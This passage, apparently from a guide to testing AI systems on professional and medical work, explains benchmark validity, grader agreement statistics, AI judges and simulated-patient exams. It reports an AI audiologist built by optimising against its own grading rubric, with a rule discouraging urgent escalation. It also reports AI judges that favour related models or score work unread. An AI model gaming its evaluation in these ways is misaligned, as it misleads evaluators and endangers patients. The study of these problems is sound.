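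The results for reordering are weaker than the paper's summary suggests when it describes models that "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". Without the image, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points after reordering, which amounts to ten questions. With the image, most models did slightly better after reordering.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3 from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%, while GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. GPT-5 was often using the image, since it gave the new correct answer about half the time, and a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues take the falls as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers, but the replacement images may have been harder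 to interpret.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) offers evidence that high scores can reflect knowledge. It scores ten models on their diagnoses of hospital cases and on the reasoning they gave. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores always differed by less than three points, and knowing one removed about 41% of the uncertainty about the other. This doesn't rule out superficial pattern matching, though the paper concludes that it does. A model can reach a diagnosis by any route and then write a sensible case for it. Gu and colleagues read models' explanations and found correct answers supported by descriptions of features that were not in the image.

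A tester can also remove the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did so in September 2026 for 2,576 questions, using another model to judge whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which still scored highest. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

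Part of this fall comes from questions that make no sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, which has many correct answers. Such questions don't explain the whole fall, because it was nearly as large on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases that ask for a diagnosis or the next step. Lasik and colleagues selected Polish questions that a reader could answer from the text alone, and their best model still averaged only 63% across the exams. People would lose marks too, since recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. But for a telephone health service, the score without options is more relevant, because callers don't supply four possible diagnoses.

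It also matters for hospitals that want a small model they can run on their own computers. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, each developer's larger model outscored its smaller one, by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without them. A hospital that compared the two models only on multiple-choice scores would underestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing the smaller one.

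### Kinds of validity

A model can pass all these checks and still be good at the wrong thing. Specialists in testing have names for the kinds of evidence that would show otherwise. Take a benchmark that is supposed to measure knowledge of tax law:

- Content validity is the degree to which the questions cover all the important parts of the subject. A benchmark with nothing on inheritance would lack it.
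- Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance, such as the number of errors in the tax returns a system goes on to prepare.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing. Models that do well on this benchmark should do well on another tax benchmark.
- Discriminant validity means that scores agree less with tests of different things. If the benchmark ranked models exactly as a geography quiz did, it would probably be measuring general ability.

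A test's questions can differ from real use in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would handle the awkward numbers in a real calculation. The *JAMA* questions have a similar problem as a test of reading medical images. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged the *JAMA* questions mostly solvable from text, so a high score on them would not show that a company's image-reading product can read images well.

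In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues also recorded how often developers deal with such problems. The benchmarks came from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 reviewers assessed them:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 42.6% reused data from an existing benchmark, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get.
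- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without a conference paper. Its recommendations include defining the construct (what the benchmark is meant to measure), making sure nothing else affects the score, testing for contamination, keeping some questions private, reporting uncertainty and studying the errors.

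That last recommendation can change a score substantially. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier set of instructions for the Polish exams included a sample answer, which biased some models towards it. After they rewrote the instructions and restricted the output to permitted answers, Qwen3.5-9B's score on the English version of the medical finals rose from 2.4% to 78.5%. The model's medical knowledge had not changed, and a buyer who saw only the lower score would have rejected it for failing to follow a format.

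### Measuring validity with statistics

Convergent and discriminant validity are claims about correlations, so a researcher with enough scores can test them. Kearns (2025) did this in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles included detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and parsing logical formulas.

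The usual method is factor analysis, which assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce all the observed scores. With a single capability, it looks like this:

score on a test = loading × capability + error

A test's loading on a capability is how strongly its scores depend on that capability. Two tests of the same capability should both have high loadings on it, which is called convergent validity. A test of something else should have a low loading on it, which is called discriminant validity. The error term accounts for effects specific to one test, such as confusing instructions.

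For language models, this method tends to rediscover size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so one factor can dominate without being a skill in any useful sense. When Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine a model's size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds size explicitly:

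capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

It also replaces the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, similar to the one bar examiners use. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was most strongly linked to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third to multi-step puzzles.

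Kearns credits the explicit use of size with showing that the dominant factor was an illusion. His own results suggest that the curve was mainly responsible, because a version with the curve but without size split the variance almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity. He also hid each kind of puzzle in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the rest. His method had an average error of 1.16, against 1.47 for the main alternative and 3.56 for size alone, but its advantage over the main alternative could be due to chance (p = 0.64).

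The same method could show whether medical benchmarks measure medical knowledge or mostly general ability. A researcher would need scores for many models on several medical tests, and on tests of other subjects for comparison. Kearns's factors cannot answer that question because his puzzles are all multiple-choice and include no professional exams. Testing predictive validity would require a record of how the same models performed at work, which no collection of benchmark scores contains.

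## Panels of experts and AI models as judges

Much professional work has no single right answer. Two good accountants can write quite different letters about the same tax bill, and a nurse can question a caller well in many ways. Testers need judges to score such work, usually people from the profession but increasingly AI models too. The score then depends on the judges as well as the system, so testers also need evidence of how well the judges score.

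### Three ways to use a panel

In rubric grading, judges mark each answer against a written list of criteria. A rubric for the telephone assistant might give points for asking when the chest pain began and deduct them for telling the caller to wait until morning. The scores show which criteria the system misses, but a rubric covers only what its writers thought of.

In a blinded pairwise comparison, judges see two pieces of work on the same task and choose the better one without knowing who produced either. This can capture qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, such as whether a client would trust the tone of a letter. The result is a win rate, which depends on the person or system used for comparison, so an assistant could beat a tired nurse on every call and still be unsafe.

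Experts first agree on the right answer to each case, and the tester then scores the system against this consensus. This design takes the least work to reuse, because the tester can score any number of systems once the experts have finished. But the consensus does not show how much the experts disagreed at first.

Whichever design the tester picks, the value of the result depends on who the judges are, who pays them, what they know about the source of the work, how many judge each item, and how disagreements are handled. Suppose the maker of the telephone assistant hires three of its own nurses, tells them which calls its product handled, and drops every call on which they differ. The product could score very well, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from the score. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, expects judges to be independent, but research practice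 varies a lot. A scoping review by Yang (2026) concludes that human evaluation of language models in health care is not standardised enough, and calls for common definitions, judging criteria and guidance for evaluators.

### How far judges agree

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same work. Suppose two judges each read the same 100 answers:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
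| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, so raw agreement is 84%. But each judge passes 90% of everything, and two people who handed out passes at that rate without reading a word would also agree often. They would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges filled:

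kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.11 is very poor. Some researchers think this interpretation is too harsh. When nearly every answer is good, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can make kappa very low, even if the judges read carefully.

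The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient that is less sensitive to this. He assumed that judges guess on only some of the answers, and he estimated how many from how evenly the verdicts split. Every answer counts as a possible guess when the split is 50–50, but only 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 36% do when it is 90–10. Half of those guesses would match by luck, so chance agreement is 18% and the coefficient is (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.80.

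The same 100 answers therefore give 0.11 or 0.80, and reporting only one of these figures can make the panel look useless or excellent. Which figure is better depends on what the tester needs from the judges. Both judges passed 90% of the answers, so they support the same overall conclusion about the system. But of the ten answers that Judge A failed, Judge B failed only two, and chance alone would have produced one. If the panel's job is to find the dangerous answers, the low kappa is the right warning. A tester who publishes the whole table lets readers decide for themselves.

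"Percentage agreement" can mean different things. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) requires at least three experts and 60% agreement for its benchmark of design quality. If three experts split two to one, agreement is 67% if it means the share of experts in the majority, but 33% if it means the share of pairs who agree. The split would pass the 60% threshold only under the first definition.

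### Grading against a rubric

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which contains 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, a rubric for a call about chest pain might give 10 points for sending the caller to an emergency department, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for suggesting a painkiller and a nap. An answer that recommends the emergency department, a painkiller and a nap, but doesn't ask when the pain began, would earn 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%.

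Serious mistakes lose many points, but an average over thousands of conversations can still hide them. According to the survey, leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, yet performance fell by a third in the worst case, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Buyers should therefore ask for separate scores on emergencies.

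Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even though the only choices are yes and no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 81.8% of the variation in disagreement remained unexplained after accounting for which physician was grading and which criterion was at issue. Replacing a harsh grader or rewriting a vague criterion would therefore leave most of the variation in place. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements are ties. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in one physician's grading. A tester could fix both problems at modest cost by adding a third grader and having graders repeat some cases.

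*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026) presents a single rubric meant for many kinds of health content. OMNI has ten headings, including accuracy, safety, empathy and recognising uncertainty. Under each heading, judges rate whether the output meets the standard on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark the heading not applicable. They start at the lowest rating and move up only if they find no fault that rules out the higher one, so the worst fault under a heading decides its score.

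Fifteen clinicians used the rubric to rate 250 items. The items were answers to health questions from Reddit, health images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters from cancer specialists to family doctors. AI systems produced 200 of the items, and the other 50 were Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. Three or four clinicians rated each item without knowing which model had produced it, giving 9,600 ratings.

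Two clinicians gave the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of content. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two positive ratings and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that many of the differences were in the strength of an opinion rather than its direction. This is partly right, but merging categories also raises the agreement expected by chance. Two judges picking at random from the five options would agree 20% of the time before the ratings were merged and 36% afterward.

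Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, in a version for ordered scales that gives partial credit when ratings are close. On a four-point scale, this version counts ratings one step apart as 89% agreement, even when one is "disagree" and the other is "agree". Two clinicians could therefore disagree on whether an answer is safe and still contribute to a high coefficient.

The Reddit results also need careful interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% positive ratings under nine of the ten headings, while the physicians' replies received at least 45% negative ratings under nine. But Cornelisse and colleagues say they did not intend the physicians' replies as a benchmark of physicians' performance. The replies came from volunteers on a public forum, whose credentials the researchers did not check. A quick reply without references or a sympathetic opening also loses marks on this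 rubric, even if the advice is sound.

All fifteen clinicians said they would reuse or recommend the rubric, but all were investigators on the study, and two had also sat on the panel that refined the rubric. They were unpaid, which removes one motive for leniency, but they still had a reason to want their own project to succeed. Outsiders' opinions would be more informative, as would a measurement of grading time, which the study did not record.

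### AI and human audiologists

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade whole consultations about hearing problems, rather than single answers as OMNI's judges did. Their system combines GPT-5 with tools for reading hearing tests and 19 written rules on how to run a consultation. The system and 17 practising audiologists questioned the same AI-simulated patients by text, in Chinese or English. Two from a panel of four audiologists then graded each transcript on 21 items, without knowing whether it came from the AI.

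The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 on the main score, compared with 2.96 for the humans, and scored higher in all 58 cases. All four graders scored the AI higher on average, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. Seventeen of the human consultations and one of the AI's failed to escalate appropriately, for instance to a specialist, according to both of their graders. The only item without a clear difference was whether the audiologist had made anything up.

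For numerical scores like these, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is the reliability ratio from classical test theory applied to judges. For one grader it was 0.57, which is moderate. If the graders' errors are independent, averaging several of them helps in a predictable way:

reliability of k judges = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.57, two judges reach 0.73, the figure Li and colleagues report, and four would reach 0.84. A tester can use the formula to choose the size of a panel before paying for it. But extra judges only average out individual errors, so they cannot correct an error that all the judges share.

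The shared fault here is the rubric. While building the system, Li and colleagues had another AI model score its practice consultations on the same 21 items and turn the lessons into rules. The human audiologists never saw the rubric, so the AI had an advantage like that of a student who has practised against the marking scheme. Its lead was largest, at 1.92 points, on the item covering written plans and other help for the patient in following advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and that blinding alone does not remove it.

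Li and Mo also list several of the 19 rules that clinicians would have to revise before anyone used the system. One of them discourages urgent escalation when a specialist has already seen the patient about a sudden symptom, even if the patient is getting worse. The system won every case with that rule in place. Li and Mo are also affiliated with a company, Orka Labs. An outside group could test how much this matters by writing its own rubric, with extra weight on safety, and regrading the transcripts.

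### Comparing work side by side

The largest test of AI on professional work outside medicine, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses pairwise comparison. It covers 44 occupations that people do mainly on a computer, including accountants and software developers. These have the highest total wages of such occupations in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, at least 30 per occupation. A typical task comes with reference files, takes an expert about seven hours and ends in a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal memo.

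The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Experts from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If the experts made each comparison separately, that is roughly 2,000 hours of skilled labour, more than most buyers could pay for.

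Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human's. OpenAI ran the study, so a competitor's model coming first is some reassurance that the results weren't biased towards OpenAI's own models. Claude did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate. A client who cares mostly about correct figures might therefore have preferred GPT-5, even though it came second overall.

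Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but this only partly blinded the judges, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Judges who recognise a machine's style may score it lower or higher as a result. A tester can check for this bias by asking judges to guess the source of each piece, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed correctly with the verdicts of those who didn't.

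Two experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues do not correct this figure for chance because, they say, the usual statistics fit their three-step scale less well, although weighted versions of those statistics exist for ordered scales. The correction would matter because chance agreement rises when one side wins most comparisons. If ties never happened and each side won half the time, judges who voted at random would agree on 50% of comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and judges who voted at random at that rate would agree on about 78%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because those models' work is easier to tell from a human's, but chance could also explain part of it.

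A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. OpenAI had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged the work unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred the AI's version. In most of the rest, they found it usable but weaker than the human's.

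These scores are more than a year old. The latest ones, from GDPval-AA v2.1, use Elo points instead, the system used to rate chess players. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised a small model from 879 to 1,565 points by training it on synthetic professional tasks. By the usual Elo formula, the trained version should beat the original about 98% of the time. Their second model reached an estimated 1,612, within the range of the leading models they compared it with. But these scores rank models against each other, so a law firm can't use them to determine how often a lawyer would still have done the work better.

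GDPval also tests only part of each job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and exclude work that depends on talking to people or on a firm's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Settling on an answer

Experts can reach a consensus by voting, by discussing the case, or by leaving it to a senior colleague. The University of Sheffield's Information School combines some of these methods when it rates its own staff's research. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) describes how two reviewers read each article and recommend a score, and then a management team agrees the final rating. A weaker method is to circulate a draft until nobody objects. The OMNI team approved its rubric that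 way, and Cornelisse and colleagues admit that people can stay silent or defer to others without agreeing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether discussion improves experts' judgments of AI safety research. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were. To see whether discussion helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had discussed the proposal separately. Agreement within a pair would be weaker evidence, because two people who have just talked will agree more even if one has simply worn the other down.

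Agreement between the separate pairs started at 53%, about what coin tosses would give, and reached 68% for revised judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The paper credits discussion and the confidence filter together, but its detailed figures show that discussion alone did not help:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
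| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Still, a tester should not assume that a meeting improves a panel's verdicts. Recording confidence takes almost no effort and seems at least as useful as a meeting.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. A stricter method, which uses only the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement. The filter is reasonable if the aim is a test with trustworthy labels, but it removes the close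 calls that make up much of a reviewer's job.

### AI models as judges

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers overnight for a small fraction of what experts charge. OpenAI built one from GPT-5 for GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the AI judge was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as judges, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because their AI judge could not grade them reliably.

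Other researchers now rely on AI judges for the same tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much useful work AI systems do per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with professionals' work. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons used to check it, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Three AI judges from different companies agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, which is encouraging only if they don't make the same mistakes.

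AI judges have several well-documented biases, including a tendency to favour work by related models. GDPval's judge matched the human experts less well on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which are the ones OpenAI would most want to measure. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another developer.

The order of the options matters too. In the TASTE study, swapping two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders reduces the problem, but a judge whose answer changes with the order has only a weak preference. The test itself can make this worse. In the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, the position skew was 0.916 before they randomised the sides and about 0.5 afterwards. With a skew as high as 0.916, a judge who always picks the same side can appear to have good judgement.

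AI judges can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. When instructed to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. Because the wording of the instructions changed the pass mark, anyone who reports an AI judge's pass rate should publish the instructions with it.

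An AI judge can agree with experts without having evaluated the work. Langfeldt and colleagues asked three models from 2024 and early 2025 to score 58 articles that the Sheffield panel had rated. The models' scores correlated moderately with the panel's ratings, whether the models read the whole article or only its title and abstract. A reader who has not seen the methods or results cannot have assessed them, so Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores guesses. Evaluators can test any AI judge this way, by withholding material it needs and checking whether its scores still match the experts', just as they can hide the X-ray from a model that takes a medical exam.

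TASTE gives the clearest comparison between AI and expert judgement. Models chose between two proposals, so guessing would match the experts' labels 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. The other models tested by August 2026 scored close to chance, including some that lead on other benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking below Fable 5 is unreliable. With more computation, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

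One cause of the poor scores was that the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, even though the rubric they were given told them not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. The models are therefore probably better at judging proposals than the headline score suggests, but a company could not have known that without experts' labels to compare against.

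### Correcting an AI judge with a human-checked sample

A tester does not have to choose between a cheap biased judge and expensive experts. The AI judge can grade everything while people regrade a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample shows how far off the AI judge is:

corrected pass rate = AI judge's rate overall − (AI judge's rate in the sample − humans' rate in the sample)

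Suppose the AI judge passes 90% of all answers and also 90% of the sample, while humans pass 84% of the sample. The AI judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 90% − (90% − 84%) = 84%. If the AI judge had passed 92% of the sample instead, the sample's answers would have been slightly better than usual, and the estimate would be 90% − (92% − 84%) = 82%.

In the first case, the AI judge makes the estimate more precise, even though the corrected figure is the same as the humans' own 84%. Say the AI judge graded 10,000 answers and humans also graded a sample of 200 of them. In that sample, humans failed 16 answers that the AI judge had passed and passed 4 that it had failed. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, against 5.1 for the human sample alone. If the only disagreements had been 12 answers that the AI judge passed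 and the humans failed, the margin would shrink to about 3.3 points. An AI judge that agreed with people no better than chance would not reduce the margin at all.

The correction adjusts the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. In the example with 16 and 4 disagreements, the AI judge passed half of the 32 answers that humans failed. The company could publish the 84% figure with some confidence, but it could not use that AI judge to stop bad advice before it reached a caller.

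For the correction to work, the tester has to draw the sample at random, hide the AI judge's verdicts from the human graders, and repeat the exercise for each system, since a judge that overrates one model by 6 points may overrate a model closely related to itself by 12. The tester also needs to check the human verdicts. If the graders agree no better than the two judges with a kappa of 0.11, another pair might fail a different set of answers, and the correction would reflect the quirks of the graders chosen.

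### When the system may be better than its judges

All these methods treat the experts' verdict as the standard, which becomes a problem when a system is more accurate than they are. Suppose every case has one right answer and one wrong one, and each judge picks the right one 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two judges then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A system that was always right would match a judge only 80% of the time, so the tester would count a fifth of its correct answers as mistakes.

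The same arithmetic can help detect a system that is better than the judges. A system that was right 85% of the time would agree with each judge on 71% of cases, more often than the judges agree with each other. In general, a system that agrees with experts more than they agree among themselves is probably better than a typical expert on that panel. This inference fails if the system makes the same mistakes as the experts, which is quite likely if it learned from the textbooks they studied.

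Pairwise comparison works somewhat better, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. They still judge by what they can see, so a panel will notice a clear layout, a kind tone and a tidy plan but may miss an error in a step that none of its members would have attempted. As systems improve, such errors will probably make up a larger share of those that remain, and a rising win rate will be weaker evidence about them.

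A panel can still establish that the system meets a minimum standard, which is to avoid the mistakes that competent professionals recognise. It can also find cases where the system and the experts disagree. Those cases deserve a second look instead of an automatic mark against the system. For some, there is eventually an outcome to check against, such as a biopsy result, a tribunal's ruling on a tax claim, or a machine that runs again after the repair. For the others, the tester can give new experts both answers, unlabelled, with the sources and plenty of time.

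A second review of the ratings has to cover the AI's wins as well as its losses, because reviewing the losses alone can only make the system look better. When OpenAI had experts re-examine GPT-5's losses in GDPval, 23% of the new ratings favoured the AI. If the experts had also re-examined its wins, some of the new ratings would presumably have favoured the human.

Whether a model beats experts also depends on what tools the experts had. Zeinali and colleagues compared an open model, GLM 5.2, with professionals who worked alone and with professionals who used AI. According to their AI judge, the model matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work. The comparison with AI-assisted work is the one that matters for a firm whose staff already use AI. Judges could also use AI to check calculations or look up a ruling, and would probably catch more errors.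 The tester would then have to make sure that the judges' AI was not closely related to the model being tested.

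## Testing in simulated cases

In a simulated case, the AI system has to find out the facts that a written case would supply. If an actor calls a medical telephone assistant and says only "my chest feels funny", the assistant must choose what to ask, notice when an answer changes what might be wrong, decide what to advise while some facts are still missing, and word the advice so that the caller will follow it. Early mistakes affect later decisions, so an assistant that never asks about breathlessness will give advice without knowing whether the caller has it. In Miller's pyramid of clinical competence, moving from written to simulated cases is the step from "knows how" to "shows how".

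### The structured clinical examination

Medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors this way in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move round a circuit of rooms, called stations, and spend the same few minutes in each. They might question a standardised patient who complains of coughing up blood at one station, examine a knee at another, and explain to an anxious parent why a child doesn't need antibiotics at a third. The exam needs many stations because performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another. A different examiner usually watches each station, which limits the effect of a single harsh marker.

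Each station has a pack with one part for the actor and one for the examiner. The actor's part gives the patient's history, including which details to volunteer and which to reveal only if asked. The examiner's part describes what a good candidate would find out and do. In a British pack for the patient who coughs up blood, the examiner's part lists suitable investigations, including a chest X-ray, a detailed CT scan, a camera examination of the airways and a breathing test.

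Examiners score a checklist of specific actions, rate broader skills such as communication, or do both. At many schools, each examiner also judges the candidate's overall performance as a clear pass, borderline or a clear fail, and the station's pass mark is the average checklist score of the borderline group. If four borderline candidates score 11, 12, 12 and 13 out of 20, the pass mark is 12. A company that tests one AI system has no borderline group, so it would have to put human candidates through the same stations or ask judges to estimate a pass mark, as exam bodies do for written papers.

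Checklists also reward thoroughness, so a language model can gain marks by asking forty questions, even though a caller with chest pain would hang up before answering them all. The time limit at each station partly prevents this, and testers of AI systems should keep it.

### AMIE and the primary care doctors

Google used the OSCE format to test AMIE, a language model it had trained to hold diagnostic conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors, ten in India and ten in Canada. Of the 159 cases, 75 came from an OSCE laboratory in India, 70 from one in Canada, and 14 from samples for a British exam for physicians. The cases covered cardiology, respiratory medicine, gastroenterology, neurology, internal medicine, urology, obstetrics and gynaecology, but not psychiatry or paediatrics.

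Twenty actors played the patients. For each case, an actor held two text chats of up to 20 minutes each, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order. The actors did not know which was which, and both had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. Afterwards, the doctor and AMIE each listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and proposed a plan. The actors rated the conversations, and three specialists from a pool of 33 graded each transcript and plan without knowing its source. The specialists came from the same field and region as the case and knew the correct diagnosis.

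AMIE named the correct diagnosis more often than the doctors did, both as its first diagnosis and anywhere on its list. Counting the whole list favours AMIE, because it gave ten diagnoses and the doctors averaged 5.4, but counting only first diagnoses avoids this bias. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The specialists found no clear difference in how often AMIE and the doctors made things up, or in whether they correctly judged the need for an in-person or video consultation. Judging that need is probably one of the most important skills for a telephone advice line.

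Tu and colleagues also had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. According to an automated grader, these were about as accurate as the diagnoses from its own conversations. AMIE was therefore roughly as good as the doctors at drawing out information and better at interpreting it. Simulated cases, unlike written ones, test how well information is drawn out, but AMIE's diagnostic lead came from interpretation, which a good written case could have tested.

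The text-only format may have handicapped the doctors. They normally talk to patients, and live text chat was unfamiliar to them despite two practice sessions. They could not hear a wheeze or see a patient wince. AMIE had trained for this format on simulated chats that averaged 21 turns, compared with about 150 in the recordings of real visits in its training data. It also wrote longer and tidier replies, which readers might take for extra care. This style could also have helped the actors and specialists guess which consultations were AMIE's. The comparison is fair evidence about a text service staffed by doctors who rarely use text, but much weaker evidence about how AMIE compares with a doctor on the telephone. Tu and colleagues caution against treating it as representative of usual practice.

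The simulated patients were in some ways easier to diagnose than real ones. The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who know how to describe symptoms. Only ten of the 159 cases were designed around a patient with no new worrying illness, although primary care is mostly ruling illness out. An AI system that diagnoses illness too readily would therefore do better on these cases than in a clinic.

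AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a model several generations old, so the study provides little evidence about the limits of current systems, but its design remains useful. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extends that design to three visits, usually about two days apart, with new information at each. A candidate system then has to revise its own earlier plan, a skill that a single conversation can't test.

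### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) covers 960 of its answers, collected within four days of the launch. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent.

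Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood results. Each of these 60 vignettes then appeared in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had offered false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the right answers from clinical guidelines. They judged that 30 vignettes had a single right level and that two neighbouring levels were acceptable for the rest. These are the results for the clear ones:

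| Right advice | Vignettes | Answers | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
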